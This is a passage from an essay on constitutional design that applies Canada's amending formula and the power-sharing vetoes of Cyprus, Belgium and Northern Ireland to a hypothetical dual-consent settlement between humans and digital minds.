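The settlement could require both consents for changes to some subjects and only one for others. If humans want to divide their own tenth of the resources differently, for example, there seems to be little reason for digital minds to vote on it. Canada's constitution has had different amendment rules for different subjects since 1982, and Canadians have argued ever since about which subject a change belongs to. Applying Canada's experience to humans and digital minds is an inference, because its provinces are not different kinds of mind and can't copy their residents.

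### Canada's five procedures

Before 1982, Canada needed the British Parliament to change the main parts of its constitution. When Canadian politicians wrote their own amending formula, every province wanted a say, according to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *amending formula* (2019). The result was Part V of the Constitution Act, 1982, which contains five amending procedures (full text in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts 1867 to 1982*).

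| Subject of the amendment | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Anything without a procedure of its own, plus some listed matters such as the Senate's powers and new provinces | Parliament and at least seven of the ten provinces, with at least half the provincial population |
| The monarchy, the make-up of the Supreme Court, Part V itself and a few other matters | Parliament and all ten provinces |
| A provision that applies to only some provinces, such as a boundary | Parliament and the provinces concerned |
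| The federal executive and the two houses of Parliament, apart from matters listed above | Parliament alone |
| A province's own constitution, apart from matters that need unanimity | That province alone |

Canadians call the general procedure in the first row "7/50". Provinces consent through votes in their legislatures. The Senate, Parliament's appointed upper house, can delay most amendments for 180 days but cannot stop them if the House of Commons approves them again.

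The list of matters that need unanimity addresses particular fears. For example, no province can have fewer members of the Commons than it had senators in 1982. This guarantees four seats to Prince Edward Island, which has about 154,000 people, and larger provinces cannot take them away without the island's consent.

Canada has amended its constitution once under the 7/50 formula, in 1983, and never by unanimity. It has used the procedure for provisions that concern only some provinces at least seven times. Small local changes may come up more often, so the record doesn't prove that the difference in procedures caused this gap. It does suggest that a shared constitution would be difficult to amend even in minor ways if every change required its hardest procedure.

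One of those local amendments also shows that a narrow procedure can leave minorities unprotected. In 1997, 73% of Newfoundland's voters supported replacing its church-run schools with a single public system. The province and Parliament then amended the constitution, although many Catholics and Pentecostals objected to losing their schools. Nobody outside Newfoundland needed a veto, but the procedure also gave none to these religious minorities. Similarly, an amendment that concerns only digital minds could let a majority of copies mistreat the rest, so the digital minority would need rights that it could enforce in court.

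### Deadlines and opt-outs

A 7/50 amendment cannot take effect until a year after the first legislature approves it, unless every province has voted for or against it sooner. It lapses if it hasn't taken effect within three years. The minimum gives slower legislatures time to consider the change, and the maximum stops old consents from accumulating. The Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the United States Constitution, on congressional pay, had no time limit. Congress proposed it in 1789, and the states finished ratifying it in 1992.

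Old consents would be a bigger problem for digital minds than for humans. If the digital population doubles every year, the minds that voted at the start make up at most an eighth of it three years later, and their consent might no longer represent the digital constituency. Both sides should therefore vote on the same day, after a waiting period long enough for humans to understand the proposal.

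Provinces can also opt out of some 7/50 amendments. If an amendment reduces a province's powers or rights, its legislature can reject the change by a majority of all its members, and the province then keeps its existing powers and rights. At most three provinces can opt out, because seven have to approve the amendment. Provinces cannot opt out of changes to shared institutions such as the Senate, because one province can't keep the old Senate while the others have a new one.

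Opting out can be expensive. If an amendment moved responsibility for schools to Parliament, and Parliament spent $1,000 per resident on them, the residents of a province of a million people that opted out would still pay about $1 billion in federal taxes for other provinces' schools, on top of funding their own. Part V therefore requires "reasonable compensation" when the transferred powers concern education or other cultural matters. It doesn't require compensation for health care, so a province with the right to keep its own health system might be unable to afford it.

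An opt-out works for something like a shared archive of memories, paid for by a levy on humans and digital minds. Humans who disliked it could stay out and keep their money, and nobody would need a veto. But if humans could opt out of a cut in their share of resources, the cut would not happen. When there are only two constituencies, letting one opt out of a shared decision usually gives it a veto. Opt-outs would be more useful to smaller groups within each side, such as a town or a family of emulations.

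### What happened to Meech Lake and Charlottetown

Quebec never consented to the 1982 constitution but is bound by it. In 1987 Prime Minister Brian Mulroney and the ten premiers tried to win its consent with the Meech Lake Accord. The accord recognised Quebec as a "distinct society", gave provinces a role in choosing senators and Supreme Court judges, and extended the right to compensation and the list of matters needing unanimity.

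Much of this needed only 7/50, but the changes to the Supreme Court and the amending formula needed all ten provinces. Because the politicians kept everything in one package, all of it needed unanimity. They also treated it as subject to the three-year limit, which applies only to 7/50 amendments. Quebec's legislature approved the accord first, by 95 votes to 18 on 23 June 1987, so the other provinces had until 23 June 1990.

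Newfoundland approved the accord in 1988, but under a new premier, Clyde Wells, its legislature withdrew its consent in April 1990. Part V allows this at any time before an amendment is proclaimed. In Manitoba, Elijah Harper, a Cree member of the legislature, repeatedly refused the unanimous consent his colleagues needed to bring the accord to a vote in time. The deadline passed without a vote in Manitoba or a new one in Newfoundland, and the accord failed. The other eight provinces, with more than nine-tenths of the population, had approved it, which was more than enough to pass the parts that needed only 7/50.

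This is a warning about the kind of package that could trade a smaller human share for shorter deletion reviews. The whole package has to meet the strictest rule that applies to any part of it. A trade between two shared matters adds no new consent requirement, because both already need dual consent. But adding a purely human matter would give digital minds a vote on something humans could have decided alone. The politicians at Meech Lake may have had no better choice, though, because Quebec might not have accepted the parts separately.

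Mulroney and the premiers tried again with the Charlottetown Accord of 28 August 1992, which added proposals for an elected Senate and Indigenous self-government. Part V doesn't require a referendum, but they held one on 26 October. About 55% voted no, as did majorities in six of the ten provinces, including 57% in Quebec and 68% in British Columbia. Many Quebecers thought the accord offered Quebec too little, while many westerners thought it offered too much. Each new clause had won some supporters but had also given other people a reason to reject the whole accord.

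### The position of Indigenous peoples

Harper opposed Meech Lake because it recognised Quebec as distinct but did nothing similar for Indigenous peoples, whose leaders had no part in the negotiations. Part V also gave Indigenous peoples no vote. His objection succeeded because of a scheduling rule in Manitoba's legislature, and it could have failed under a different timetable.

Section 35.1 of the Constitution Acts commits Canada's governments to meet with Indigenous representatives before amending any of three things: federal power over First Nations and their reserves, the clause protecting Indigenous rights from other parts of the constitution, and the part that recognises those rights. The prime minister is to hold a conference with the premiers and invite the representatives to discuss the amendment, but the governments can go ahead even if the representatives object. Canada's only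 successful 7/50 amendment created this commitment in 1983. The Charlottetown Accord would have required Indigenous consent to amendments that directly referred to Indigenous peoples, but voters rejected it.

Humans might offer digital minds a similar conference as a cautious first step. It would do some good by forcing humans to hear objections and defend their plans in public. But it would not protect the deletion clause if humans still wanted to abolish it afterward.

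### How an ordinary law added more vetoes

On 30 October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected sovereignty by 50.6% to 49.4%. During the campaign, Prime Minister Jean Chrétien had promised not to amend the constitution without Quebec's consent. A month after the vote, the justice minister, Allan Rock, told the Commons that a new bill would keep this promise and also require a regional consensus (openparliament.ca, 1995). Writing a veto for Quebec into Part V would have required the consent of all ten provinces, so the government used an ordinary law.

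*An Act respecting constitutional amendments* (1996) forbids federal ministers to propose certain amendments in Parliament until a majority of provinces has consented. That majority must include Ontario, Quebec, British Columbia, at least two of the three Prairie provinces and at least two of the four Atlantic provinces. In both the Prairies and the Atlantic region, the consenting provinces must together have at least half of the region's population. The first plan, announced in the Government of Canada's *The Bill on the regional veto* (1995), treated the whole West as one region. The Act does not apply to amendments that a province can already veto or opt out of.

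The regional veto works because the Commons has to approve every 7/50 amendment and ministers control most of its business. Parliament in effect let the regions use its own veto. The Government of Canada's *Act respecting constitutional amendments (regional veto)* explains that the law binds later governments but is not part of the constitution. A later Parliament could therefore repeal it by an ordinary vote.

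The table compares the provinces' power to block under the two rules. The population shares are from the 2021 census.

| Province | Share of provincial population | Can block under 7/50 with | Can block under the 1996 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 38.6% | Quebec, British Columbia or Alberta | Alone |
| Quebec | 23.1% | Ontario | Alone |
| British Columbia | 13.6% | Ontario | Alone |
| Alberta | 11.6% | Ontario | Alone |
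| Manitoba | 3.6% | Any three others | With Saskatchewan |
| Saskatchewan | 3.1% | Any three others | With Manitoba |
| Nova Scotia | 2.6% | Any three others | With New Brunswick or Newfoundland |
| New Brunswick | 2.1% | Any three others | With Nova Scotia or Newfoundland |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 1.4% | Any three others | With Nova Scotia or New Brunswick |
| Prince Edward Island | 0.4% | Any three others | Only as under 7/50 |

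Under 7/50, no province can block an amendment alone, but any four can, because only six are left. The four Atlantic provinces can do this with 6.5% of the population. Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta together have 48% and cannot, because the other seven provinces still have more than half.

The 1996 Act implicitly gives Alberta a veto, because Alberta has 63% of the Prairie population and the other two Prairie provinces can't reach half without it. Prince Edward Island gets no extra power, because its population never determines whether the Atlantic provinces reach half.

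*The Regional Veto Formula and Its Effects on Canada's Constitutional Amendment Process* (Heard and Swartz, 2009) compares the two rules using the Banzhaf Index, which measures how often one voter's choice would change the result. A simpler count also shows how much stricter the Act is. On the 2021 figures, 152 of the 1,024 possible combinations of consenting provinces satisfy 7/50, but only 24 of those also satisfy the Act.

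One side of a human–digital settlement could make the constitution harder to amend in the same way. Suppose human officials call the human vote on each amendment. Humans could pass a law forbidding those officials to call a vote until every continent's government had agreed. Each of those governments would then have a veto, without an amendment and without digital minds having any say. To prevent this, the settlement should set both a minimum and a maximum for the threshold each side can impose, and let voters force a ballot by petition.

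### How the Supreme Court classified changes to the Senate

In 2013, the federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada which procedures it would need to reform or abolish the Senate. *Reference re Senate Reform (2014)* (Snyder, 2014) summarises the Court's answer of 25 April 2014, which placed different changes under four procedures. Changing how senators were selected or how long they served needed the consent of Parliament and at least seven provinces with at least half the population of all the provinces (7/50). Abolishing the Senate needed the consent of Parliament and every province. Parliament alone could repeal the rule that senators must be worth at least $4,000, but fully repealing the rule that they must own land also needed Quebec's consent, because Quebec's senators had a special arrangement.

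The government argued that it could hold elections to advise the prime minister on Senate appointments without a constitutional amendment, because the prime minister could ignore the results. The Court replied that elected senators would have a popular mandate to oppose the Commons, which would make the Senate a different kind of body. It therefore classified the proposal by its effect, not only by whether it would change the constitution's wording.

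Abolishing the Canadian Senate would change the amending procedures, because the Senate votes on amendments. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference Re Senate Reform* gives this as a reason to require every province's consent, although abolition seemed to belong under the 7/50 procedure, where Part V puts the Senate's powers.

Judging changes by their effects makes a veto harder to evade. For example, digital minds could leave the human share at 10% on paper but redefine "resources" to exclude electricity. A rule that covered only changes to the number would allow this without human consent. But almost every change affects both sides a little, so a court has to decide how large an effect must be to require both consents, and drafters cannot always predict its decision.

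### Alberta and Quebec in 2025 and 2026

On 19 October 2026, Alberta held a referendum on ten questions, including four on whether its government should work with "other willing provinces" to amend the constitution (Elections Alberta, *Unofficial Results*, 2026). The proposed amendments would abolish the Senate, let provinces choose some senior judges, let provinces leave certain federal programmes without losing the funding, and give provincial laws priority over conflicting federal ones in some areas.

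The provincial government campaigned for a yes to all four, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘I will honour this mandate’* (2026), but all of them lost, with 42% to 47% in favour. *Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) reports that on a separate question, 74.9% chose to stay in Canada over starting the process for a binding vote on separation.

Victory would not have changed the constitution either, because abolishing the Senate would still have needed the consent of the nine other provinces and Parliament. In 2021, 62% of Alberta's voters supported removing the constitution's commitment to equalisation payments, which help poorer provinces, but the commitment remains. A vote by one side can pressure the others to negotiate but cannot replace their consent.

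Quebec has tried to do more by itself. In 2022 its legislature added clauses to the Constitution Act, 1867 stating that Quebecers form a nation and that French is Quebec's only official language. It relied on a province's power to amend its own constitution. In October 2025 the provincial government introduced a bill to give Quebec a complete written constitution, but it failed to advance before the legislature's summer break, as The Canadian Press' *Quebec adopts domestic violence law; constitution project fails to move forward* (2026) reported in June. The party behind the bill then lost all its seats in October's election.

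A legislature that uses this power classifies its own amendment as a provincial matter. That classification stands unless someone challenges it in court and wins. A digital assembly could likewise declare that a change concerned only digital minds and put it into effect before any human had time to object. Under the settlement, a change made by one side alone should therefore not take effect until the other side has had a reasonable time to challenge its classification.

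### Sorting six amendments

A similar system might sort six amendments to the example settlement as follows, assuming their subjects were all important enough to be in it.

| Proposed amendment | Class | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Divide the human tenth equally among humans | Human affairs only | Humans |
| Change how digital minds share computing time among themselves | Digital affairs only | Digital minds |
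| Cut the human share from 10% to 8% | Shared matters | Both |
| Shorten deletion reviews from 60 days to 30 | Shared matters | Both |
| Raise the digital side's threshold from half to two-thirds | The amendment rule itself | Both, in two votes several years apart |
| Limit how many copies a digital mind may make | Disputed | Depends on the classification |

Both humans and digital minds have a strong interest in deletion reviews. Only digital minds can be deleted, but humans could die if a review took too long to stop a dangerous system. The allocation of computing time is closer to a purely digital matter, but digital minds might give most of it to a few very fast minds that humans had reason to fear. Humans should then be able to ask for the change to be reclassified.

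Changes to the digital minds' own threshold for consent should also need both consents, even if digital minds might call it an internal matter. Raising it would make every shared change harder to pass, including changes that humans needed. Changes to the membership rules should need both consents too, because each side has an interest in who can give the other side's consent.

### Changing the amendment rule

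The amendment rule needs at least as much protection as anything it protects. Suppose cutting the human share needed both consents, but a pooled majority could change the amendment rule. The 72 billion digital minds could first vote to abolish the human veto and then cut the share without human consent. They could get the same result by moving resources onto the list of digital affairs. Canada prevents this by requiring unanimity for any change to Part V, which contains its amendment rules. The settlement should likewise require both consents for any change to the thresholds, the classes or the list of subjects in each.

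A drafter can avoid most of the practical doubt about whether an amendment rule can be used to change itself by stating that it covers itself, as Part V does. Some philosophers have doubted whether a rule can authorise its own replacement. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross argued in 1969 that this is contradictory, because the new rule would owe its validity to an old rule that it conflicts with. The natural reply is that the two rules apply at different times, since the new one replaces the old one only when the change takes effect.

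Canada can make its amending formula harder to change than other provisions by requiring the consent of all ten provinces instead of seven. A settlement with only two constituencies can't add the consent of a third, so its drafter could instead require a second round of simple-majority votes several years later. This is less likely than a supermajority requirement to preserve a faulty rule permanently.

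Even so, mistakes in this part of the settlement will be the hardest to correct. Part V required the prime minister and premiers to review it within fifteen years, but any change still needed every province's consent, and the formula is the same today. A scheduled review would be more useful if it ended with an automatic vote in both constituencies on any changes the reviewers recommended.

### The hard case of a limit on copying

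Digital minds could argue that they alone should decide whether to limit copying. Copying is how they reproduce, and humans would not let digital minds decide how many children a human may have. This argument is stronger if the settlement already gives humans a fixed tenth of resources and a separate vote, because new copies would then mostly reduce the resources and voting power of other digital minds.

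Humans could claim the limit on copies as theirs because, at least at first, they would own most of the computers, so a rule about what may run on them would be a rule about human property. They could also argue that more copies would mean more potentially dangerous systems to review, and that a crowded digital population would put more pressure on the human tenth, whatever the settlement promised.

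The classification would decide who had power over copying:

- If it is a human matter, humans alone could ban copying, and digital minds might be unable to replace those they lost.
- If it is a digital matter, a majority of copies could remove any limit, and digital minds that had never copied themselves would have no outside help.
- If it is a shared matter, neither side could impose or remove a limit alone, so the limit in the original settlement would stay until both agreed to change it.

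Neither side's claim to sole control over copying is convincing, because a mistake by either could badly hurt the other. The drafter can solve part of the problem by separating the rules on copies. The rule for how copies share votes belongs with the amendment rule, because it affects whether digital consent is genuine. Digital minds alone can decide how copies share computing time within the digital 90%. A cap on the total number of copies should need both consents. The founders would also have to agree on a first cap, because otherwise digital minds could veto every later proposal to create one.

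### Who should classify an amendment

Whoever classifies amendments can take away a side's veto without amending anything. If five judges on a court of nine answered to digital minds, they could rule that the split of resources is a question of digital computing budgets, and humans would then have no vote on cutting their own share. If the five answered to humans, they could rule that deletion is a question of human safety, and digital minds would have no vote on it. So neither side's assembly, nor a court that one side controls, should have the final word on classification.

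One possibility is a panel of eight judges, four chosen by each constituency. An amendment would need both consents unless at least five judges agreed that it concerned only one side. Neither side could lose its veto without the support of at least one judge it had chosen. However, ties would favour the status quo, and a side that liked the existing terms would have a reason to dispute every classification. A firm deadline would limit the delay from these disputes, but not the bias towards the status quo. The panel would also fail if a company had built the digital judges to obey it, so the tests for engineered consent should apply to those judges as well as to voters.

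The rules for choosing the panel need the same protection as the amendment rule. Otherwise, one side could take control of the panel and then of the veto. In Canada, changing the Supreme Court's composition requires unanimity. In March 2014 the Court held that this covered the eligibility rules for its three Quebec seats, so Parliament could not change them alone. The judges were ruling on their own court's protection, which is awkward but hard to avoid when there is no higher body.

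Classification should also come before the campaign. Canadian governments can ask the Supreme Court for an opinion on a proposal before they act, as the federal government did with Senate reform. If a panel classified an amendment only after the votes were counted, its members would know which classification would make the amendment pass, and the losing side would have good reason to suspect that knowing this had influenced them.

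## How vetoes between communities have worked

Drafters who expect humans and digital minds to fear each other can learn more from Cyprus, Belgium, Northern Ireland and Bosnia than from Canada, where the provinces argue but few fear one another. In those four places, rival communities share a government and each can block it. Most of their vetoes cover ordinary laws as well as amendments, so they are broader than a dual-consent rule would be. They are also vetoes between humans, so any lesson this section draws for digital minds is an inference.

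### Lijphart's case for the mutual veto

The political scientist Arend Lijphart set out the standard defence of these vetoes in the 1970s. He wanted to know how some deeply divided countries, such as his native Netherlands, had remained stable democracies. His answer was *consociation*, a system in which the main communities share power and hold vetoes. Haymond (2020), in *Minority Vetoes in Consociational Legislatures*, lists its four elements:

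- **Grand coalition.** The leaders of every major community govern together.
- **Segmental autonomy.** Each community runs its own affairs, such as schools, as far as possible.
- **Proportionality.** Seats, civil service jobs and public money roughly follow each community's size.
- **Mutual veto.** Each community can block decisions that would harm its vital interests.

The veto is needed because the other three elements don't stop a community from being outvoted. A community whose fair share is a fifth of the seats still loses whenever the others unite against it. Lijphart thought that a community would not accept such a defeat over a *vital interest*, one basic to its identity or its members' life chances, and that its leaders would then stop cooperating. He equated the mutual veto with Calhoun's concurrent majority.

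Lijphart gave three reasons for expecting communities to use their vetoes sparingly. A group that knows it can block a threat feels secure, so it has less need to block anything. Each group also knows that the others can veto in retaliation. And leaders can see that constant blocking would paralyse a government they all depend on.

The threat of retaliation works only if both groups want new decisions. Like Calhoun's appeal to deadlock, it puts little pressure on a group that is content with the existing terms. The third reason holds only if leaders want the shared government to succeed.

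The American political scientist Donald Horowitz is much less hopeful in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, a 2013 lecture. He argues that strong guarantees such as minority vetoes make paralysis a strong possibility, and that paralysis may be very hard to escape. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* (2025) draws on his work to explain one way this happens. If only vital interests justify a veto, politicians have an incentive to describe more and more issues as vital. Horowitz also sees weaknesses in the main alternative, designing elections so that politicians need votes from other communities. Those electoral rules can decay, and the coalition they hold together may then fall apart.

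Other critics worry about groups that never accepted the arrangement and use the veto to sabotage it. Haymond concedes that no design will do much good unless the groups are at least minimally willing to share power.

The cases have to be examined one at a time, because counting vetoes will not settle this argument. Lijphart considered a veto successful if it protected vital interests and people rarely used it, but a veto might be rarely used because it deters harmful proposals, because nobody makes any, or because using it is too burdensome.

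### The Cypriot rules of 1960

Cyprus is the closest precedent for a dual-consent rule. Its constitution recognised only two communities, gave each its own electoral roll and counted their representatives' votes separately on some questions. The 1960 census found 442,521 Greek Cypriots and 104,350 Turkish Cypriots, a ratio of about four to one, according to Plaza (1965), in *Report of the United Nations Mediator on Cyprus to the Secretary-General*. (Galo Plaza, a former president of Ecuador, spent six months trying to find a settlement between them.)

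The constitution was a compromise that few Cypriots had asked for. In 1955 Greek Cypriots began an armed revolt against British rule, hoping to unite the island with Greece. Turkish Cypriot leaders responded by demanding partition. In February 1959 the Greek and Turkish governments agreed in Zurich on an independent republic that could neither join Greece nor be partitioned. Britain and the leaders of both communities accepted the plan in London eight days later. The drafters rejected a referendum because they feared it would derail the agreement.

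The president of Cyprus had to be a Greek Cypriot and the vice-president a Turkish Cypriot, and each could veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. The House of Representatives had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, although a split based on population alone would have been 40 to 10, according to Country Studies' *1960 Constitution*. The *Cyprus Constitution* set four levels of difficulty for the House's decisions. The table assumes that every member votes.

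| Decision | Votes needed | Smallest group that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Most laws | A majority of the House | Any 25 members |
| Laws on taxes, municipalities or elections | A majority of each community's members | 18 Greek Cypriots or 8 Turkish Cypriots |
| Amending most of the constitution | Two-thirds of each community's members | 12 Greek Cypriots or 6 Turkish Cypriots |
| Amending a "basic article" | Not allowed | – |

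The third row is a dual-consent rule under which two-thirds of each community's representatives had to agree. The last row is stricter than dual consent, because the basic articles, which came from the Zurich agreement, could not be changed even if every Cypriot wanted to change them. These articles included the requirement for separate majorities on tax laws, so the two communities could not lawfully have replaced that veto even if they had found a better way to protect Turkish Cypriot taxpayers.

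### Taxes, the army and the town councils

The trouble began over civil service jobs, 30% of which the constitution reserved for Turkish Cypriots, who were about 18% of the population. Greek Cypriot leaders stressed a clause that applied the quota only as far as was practically possible, while Turkish Cypriots wanted it filled immediately. *The Causes of the 1963 Constitutional Breakdown*, by Papastylianos, describes how the dispute spread to taxation. The constitution let the colonial tax laws run only until the end of 1960, and Turkish Cypriot members refused to vote for several new ones because the government had not met the quota. The republic could not pass a common income tax law, so each community's assembly taxed its own members instead.

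The quota was already in the constitution, and the tax vote was the best means Turkish Cypriots had of enforcing it. Their refusal looks like a *holdout*, in which a veto-holder refuses one thing to extract a concession on another, but they were asking for something they had already been promised. A digital constituency might similarly refuse every amendment to the resource clause because humans were ignoring the deletion clause. Whether that was extortion or self-defence would depend on who was right about the deletions, which can't be determined from a vote count.

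The next dispute was over the army. The constitution called for 2,000 men, 60% Greek Cypriot and 40% Turkish Cypriot, but did not specify whether they would serve in mixed units. In August 1961 the seven Greek Cypriot ministers outvoted the three Turkish Cypriot ministers in favour of mixed units. The vice-president, Fazıl Küçük, wanted separate units and vetoed the decision. This left the republic without an army, while both communities had armed groups of their own.

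The dispute over town councils did the most damage. The constitution provided for separate Turkish Cypriot municipalities in the five largest towns and required the president and vice-president to review the arrangement within four years. Drawing the boundaries, the first step, was nearly impossible because the communities did not live in neatly separated districts. Turkish Cypriot leaders refused to include Greek Cypriots in their municipalities or to let residents choose between councils. Greek Cypriot leaders feared that separate councils would prepare the way for partition, while Turkish Cypriots worried that if one of their guarantees lapsed, the rest would follow.

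The two sides nearly settled. On 24 December 1962 the Turkish Cypriot leaders accepted a one-year trial of joint councils with generous financial terms. At the next meeting Küçük withdrew that acceptance. British and American officials believed the new Turkish ambassador had persuaded him to.

The old municipal laws were about to expire on 31 December 1962. Turkish Cypriot members proposed extending them for a year, but the Greek Cypriot members voted the extension down, so on 1 January 1963 Cyprus had no lawful municipalities. The cabinet appointed boards to run the towns, and the Turkish Cypriot assembly passed a law to keep its own councils going. In April the Supreme Constitutional Court struck down both measures. The court consisted of a neutral German judge, Ernst Forsthoff, and one judge from each community.

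The ruling did not specify how towns should be run. Forsthoff resigned in May. By some accounts he was angry that the president, Archbishop Makarios, had said he would not obey the court, although Forsthoff complained in his resignation letter that detectives had been following his assistant.

A veto normally keeps the existing arrangement in place. In Cyprus it left a gap in the law, because the tax and municipal laws had expiry dates and replacing them took separate majorities. If a human–digital settlement contains a temporary clause, such as a first cap on copying that lasts ten years, it should specify what applies afterwards if the two sides cannot agree. Keeping the old clause in force is the obvious choice, though it favours whichever side likes that clause.

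### The thirteen proposals and the breakdown

On 30 November 1963 Makarios proposed thirteen amendments to the constitution. They would have abolished the president's and vice-president's vetoes and the requirement for separate majorities, unified the municipalities and the courts, and gradually cut Turkish Cypriot quotas to match their share of the population, which he put at 18.86%. He argued that the constitution obstructed the government and was driving the communities apart. Country Studies' *1963 Constitutional Breakdown* concludes that the changes would have eliminated most of Turkish Cypriots' special rights.

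Each side had reasonable grounds to dispute the other's account. Makarios could point to real deadlocks over the army, taxes and towns. Turkish Cypriot leaders replied that the constitution had never had a fair trial, because Greek Cypriots had refused to honour the parts that protected Turkish Cypriots, and that all of Makarios's proposals were aimed at those parts. Makarios also had no lawful way to make all the changes he wanted, because several were to basic articles, which even a unanimous House could not amend.

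On 21 December, fighting broke out between the communities after police officers killed two Turkish Cypriots. By 1 January, the fighting had killed 136 Turkish Cypriots and 30 Greek Cypriots. About 25,000 Turkish Cypriots, a quarter of the community, fled their villages for armed enclaves. In 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup against Makarios, Turkey invaded, and the island has been divided since.

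### What the veto caused

The veto caused some of the paralysis. Without it, the House could have passed an income tax, the cabinet could have formed an army, and a majority could have set up unified town councils. Papastylianos counts 31 articles that required the consent or involvement of both communities, and finds neither a procedure for resolving deadlocks nor an incentive to avoid them.

The killing is much harder to blame on the veto. The armed groups and the demands for union and partition were older than the constitution. In 1964, Plaza found large numbers of armed men, under varying degrees of control, facing each other from fortified positions. Many of their weapons had come from abroad. Greece and Turkey each had troops on the island and ties to one side. Under the Treaty of Guarantee, they and Britain could each act alone to restore the constitutional order if joint action failed.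 Turkish Cypriot leaders who expected help from Turkey had less reason to compromise, as did Greek Cypriot leaders who expected help from Greece.

Papastylianos gives more weight to how each community saw the constitution. Greek Cypriots thought foreigners had imposed it on them, while Turkish Cypriots thought it made them a partner in the state instead of a minority. The president and vice-president remained leaders of their own communities first, so neither could easily treat a defeat as a normal part of politics. This explanation fits the municipal dispute well, since the two sides almost agreed on the practical question and then disagreed about what a concession would mean.

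It is also unclear whether a pooled vote would have gone better. It would have let the Greek Cypriot majority vote for union with Greece, the outcome Turkish Cypriots feared most and Turkey was prepared to resist. Without some guarantee, the Turkish Cypriot leaders would probably not have accepted independence in 1959. It seems that the veto weakened an already weak state, and that armed groups and outside powers turned a constitutional crisis into a war.

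A human–digital settlement could also be subject to outside powers. Suppose a company could update most digital voters, or a foreign government hosted their hardware. Digital negotiators might accept a compromise and withdraw it two days later after hearing from whoever controlled the servers. The tests for engineered consent would catch some of this, but they might miss a threat from the data centre's owner, because a threat can change a negotiator's answer without any modification to her mind.

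### Amending the constitution without the second community

The republic carried on without its Turkish Cypriot officials. Within months the remaining members of the House had approved conscription, a new tax system and unified municipalities, which gave Greek Cypriots much of what Makarios had proposed. They also merged the two highest courts. In November 1964 the new Supreme Court upheld that merger in *Attorney-General of the Republic v. Mustafa Ibrahim and Others* (Cyprus Law Reports, 1964). The court reasoned that the state had to keep functioning, so its institutions could ignore the rules requiring members from both communities for as long as those rules were impossible to follow. This reasoning became known as the *doctrine of necessity*.

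People still disagree about why the Turkish Cypriots were absent. Greek Cypriot lawyers usually say the Turkish Cypriots withdrew. *The Excuse of State Necessity And Its Implications on the Cyprus Conflict* (2004), which criticises the ruling, puts both "withdrawal" and "ejection" in quotation marks. Plaza reported that barricades across Nicosia kept Turkish Cypriot ministers and members from their offices, whatever their political motives for staying away.

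At first the doctrine suspended rules only so that existing institutions could work. In the 1980s the Supreme Court refused to extend it to constitutional amendments, since an amendment is permanent and an emergency is supposed to be temporary. A few years later it narrowly reversed that position. The House has since amended the constitution at least 18 times without the separate Turkish Cypriot majority that the text still requires. Politis' *Doctrine of Necessity Still Underpins Cyprus State, 62 Years On* reports that courts and governments still rely on the doctrine. Costas Paraskeva, a legal scholar it quotes, warns that the necessity "tends to become permanent".

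The most worrying part of the Cypriot record for anyone who relies on dual consent is that one side amended the constitution alone, with a court's approval, despite a firmly written rule against it. The judges had a real problem, because a state that cannot pass laws or hear appeals fails everyone in it. But if humans could shut down the digital electorate and then plead necessity, digital minds would lose their veto when they most needed it.

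### Belgium's two safeguards

Belgium has Dutch speakers in the north, French speakers in the south, a mostly French-speaking capital and a small German-speaking minority. It protects French speakers, the smaller of the two main groups, in two ways.

In Belgium, a law on the structure of the state, such as the powers of the regions, needs two-thirds of all votes in each chamber and a majority in each chamber's two language groups. If the House of Representatives has 88 Dutch-speaking and 62 French-speaking members and all of them vote, such a law needs 100 votes, including at least 45 from the Dutch group and 32 from the French group. Half of the French-speaking members, about a fifth of the House, can block it. Amending the constitution itself requires two-thirds of each chamber but no separate majorities. Dutch speakers have nearly 60% of the seats in the House, so they still need some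 French-speaking votes.

The other safeguard covers most ordinary bills. If three-quarters of a language group sign a motion claiming that a bill could seriously damage relations between the communities, they set off the *alarm bell*. This suspends the bill for 30 days while the cabinet looks for a solution. Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet has equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, and it decides by consensus. If the cabinet can't find a solution, the government will almost certainly have to resign, according to *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*.

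The signatories have to give reasons, as Haymond points out, but nobody judges whether the reasons are good enough. Even so, members have used the alarm bell procedure only twice in the federal parliament, in 1985 over a university in Limburg and in 2010 over an electoral district around Brussels.

This is partly because ringing the bell forces the whole cabinet to deal with the problem, including the ministers of the party that rang it. Belgium has also transferred many divisive subjects, including schools and culture, to regional and language-community governments, so fewer of them reach the federal parliament. And because both groups sit in the cabinet, ministers can drop a bill long before a vote if it would provoke an alarm.

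Even where a veto is rarely used, as in Belgium, the negotiations around it can deadlock for a long time. The dispute over the Brussels district had already brought down the government when French-speaking members rang the alarm bell in 2010. After the election that followed, the parties took 541 days to form another government. They split the district in 2012 as part of a larger bargain.

In a society of humans and digital minds, the alarm bell would suit ordinary laws better than constitutional amendments. It delays a bill for 30 days and makes both sides' leaders responsible for finding an answer, but a determined majority can still pass the bill afterward.

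### Northern Ireland's cross-community votes

The Belfast Agreement of 1998 ended most of the violence between unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, and nationalists, who want a united Ireland. It created an elected Assembly in which each member registers as unionist, nationalist or other. Some decisions, including the budget, need *cross-community support*, which a proposal can win in either of two ways:

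- A majority of everyone voting supports it, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists.
- At least 60% of everyone voting supports it, including at least 40% of unionists and 40% of nationalists.

The second way weakens the veto. The Assembly elected in 2022 had 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. With everyone voting, a proposal could pass with the support of only 15 unionists if at least 54 members supported it overall. But if all the nationalists and others supported it and no unionist did, it would fail despite a majority of 53 to 37. Members registered as "other" count towards the total, but their consent as a group is never required, which is similar to the problem Bosnia has with its own "Others".

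Most bills in the Northern Ireland Assembly need only a simple majority unless 30 members sign a *petition of concern*, which turns the decision into a cross-community vote. For some years the Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) had enough members to do this alone. In November 2015 the Assembly voted by 53 to 52 for same-sex marriage, but a DUP petition blocked the measure. The British Parliament later legalised same-sex marriage in Northern Ireland while the Assembly was not sitting.

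Members submitted 159 petitions between 1998 and 2017. *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies* lists the subjects of 75 of them. According to the paper, some of these seem to reflect a real concern for communal interests and others do not.

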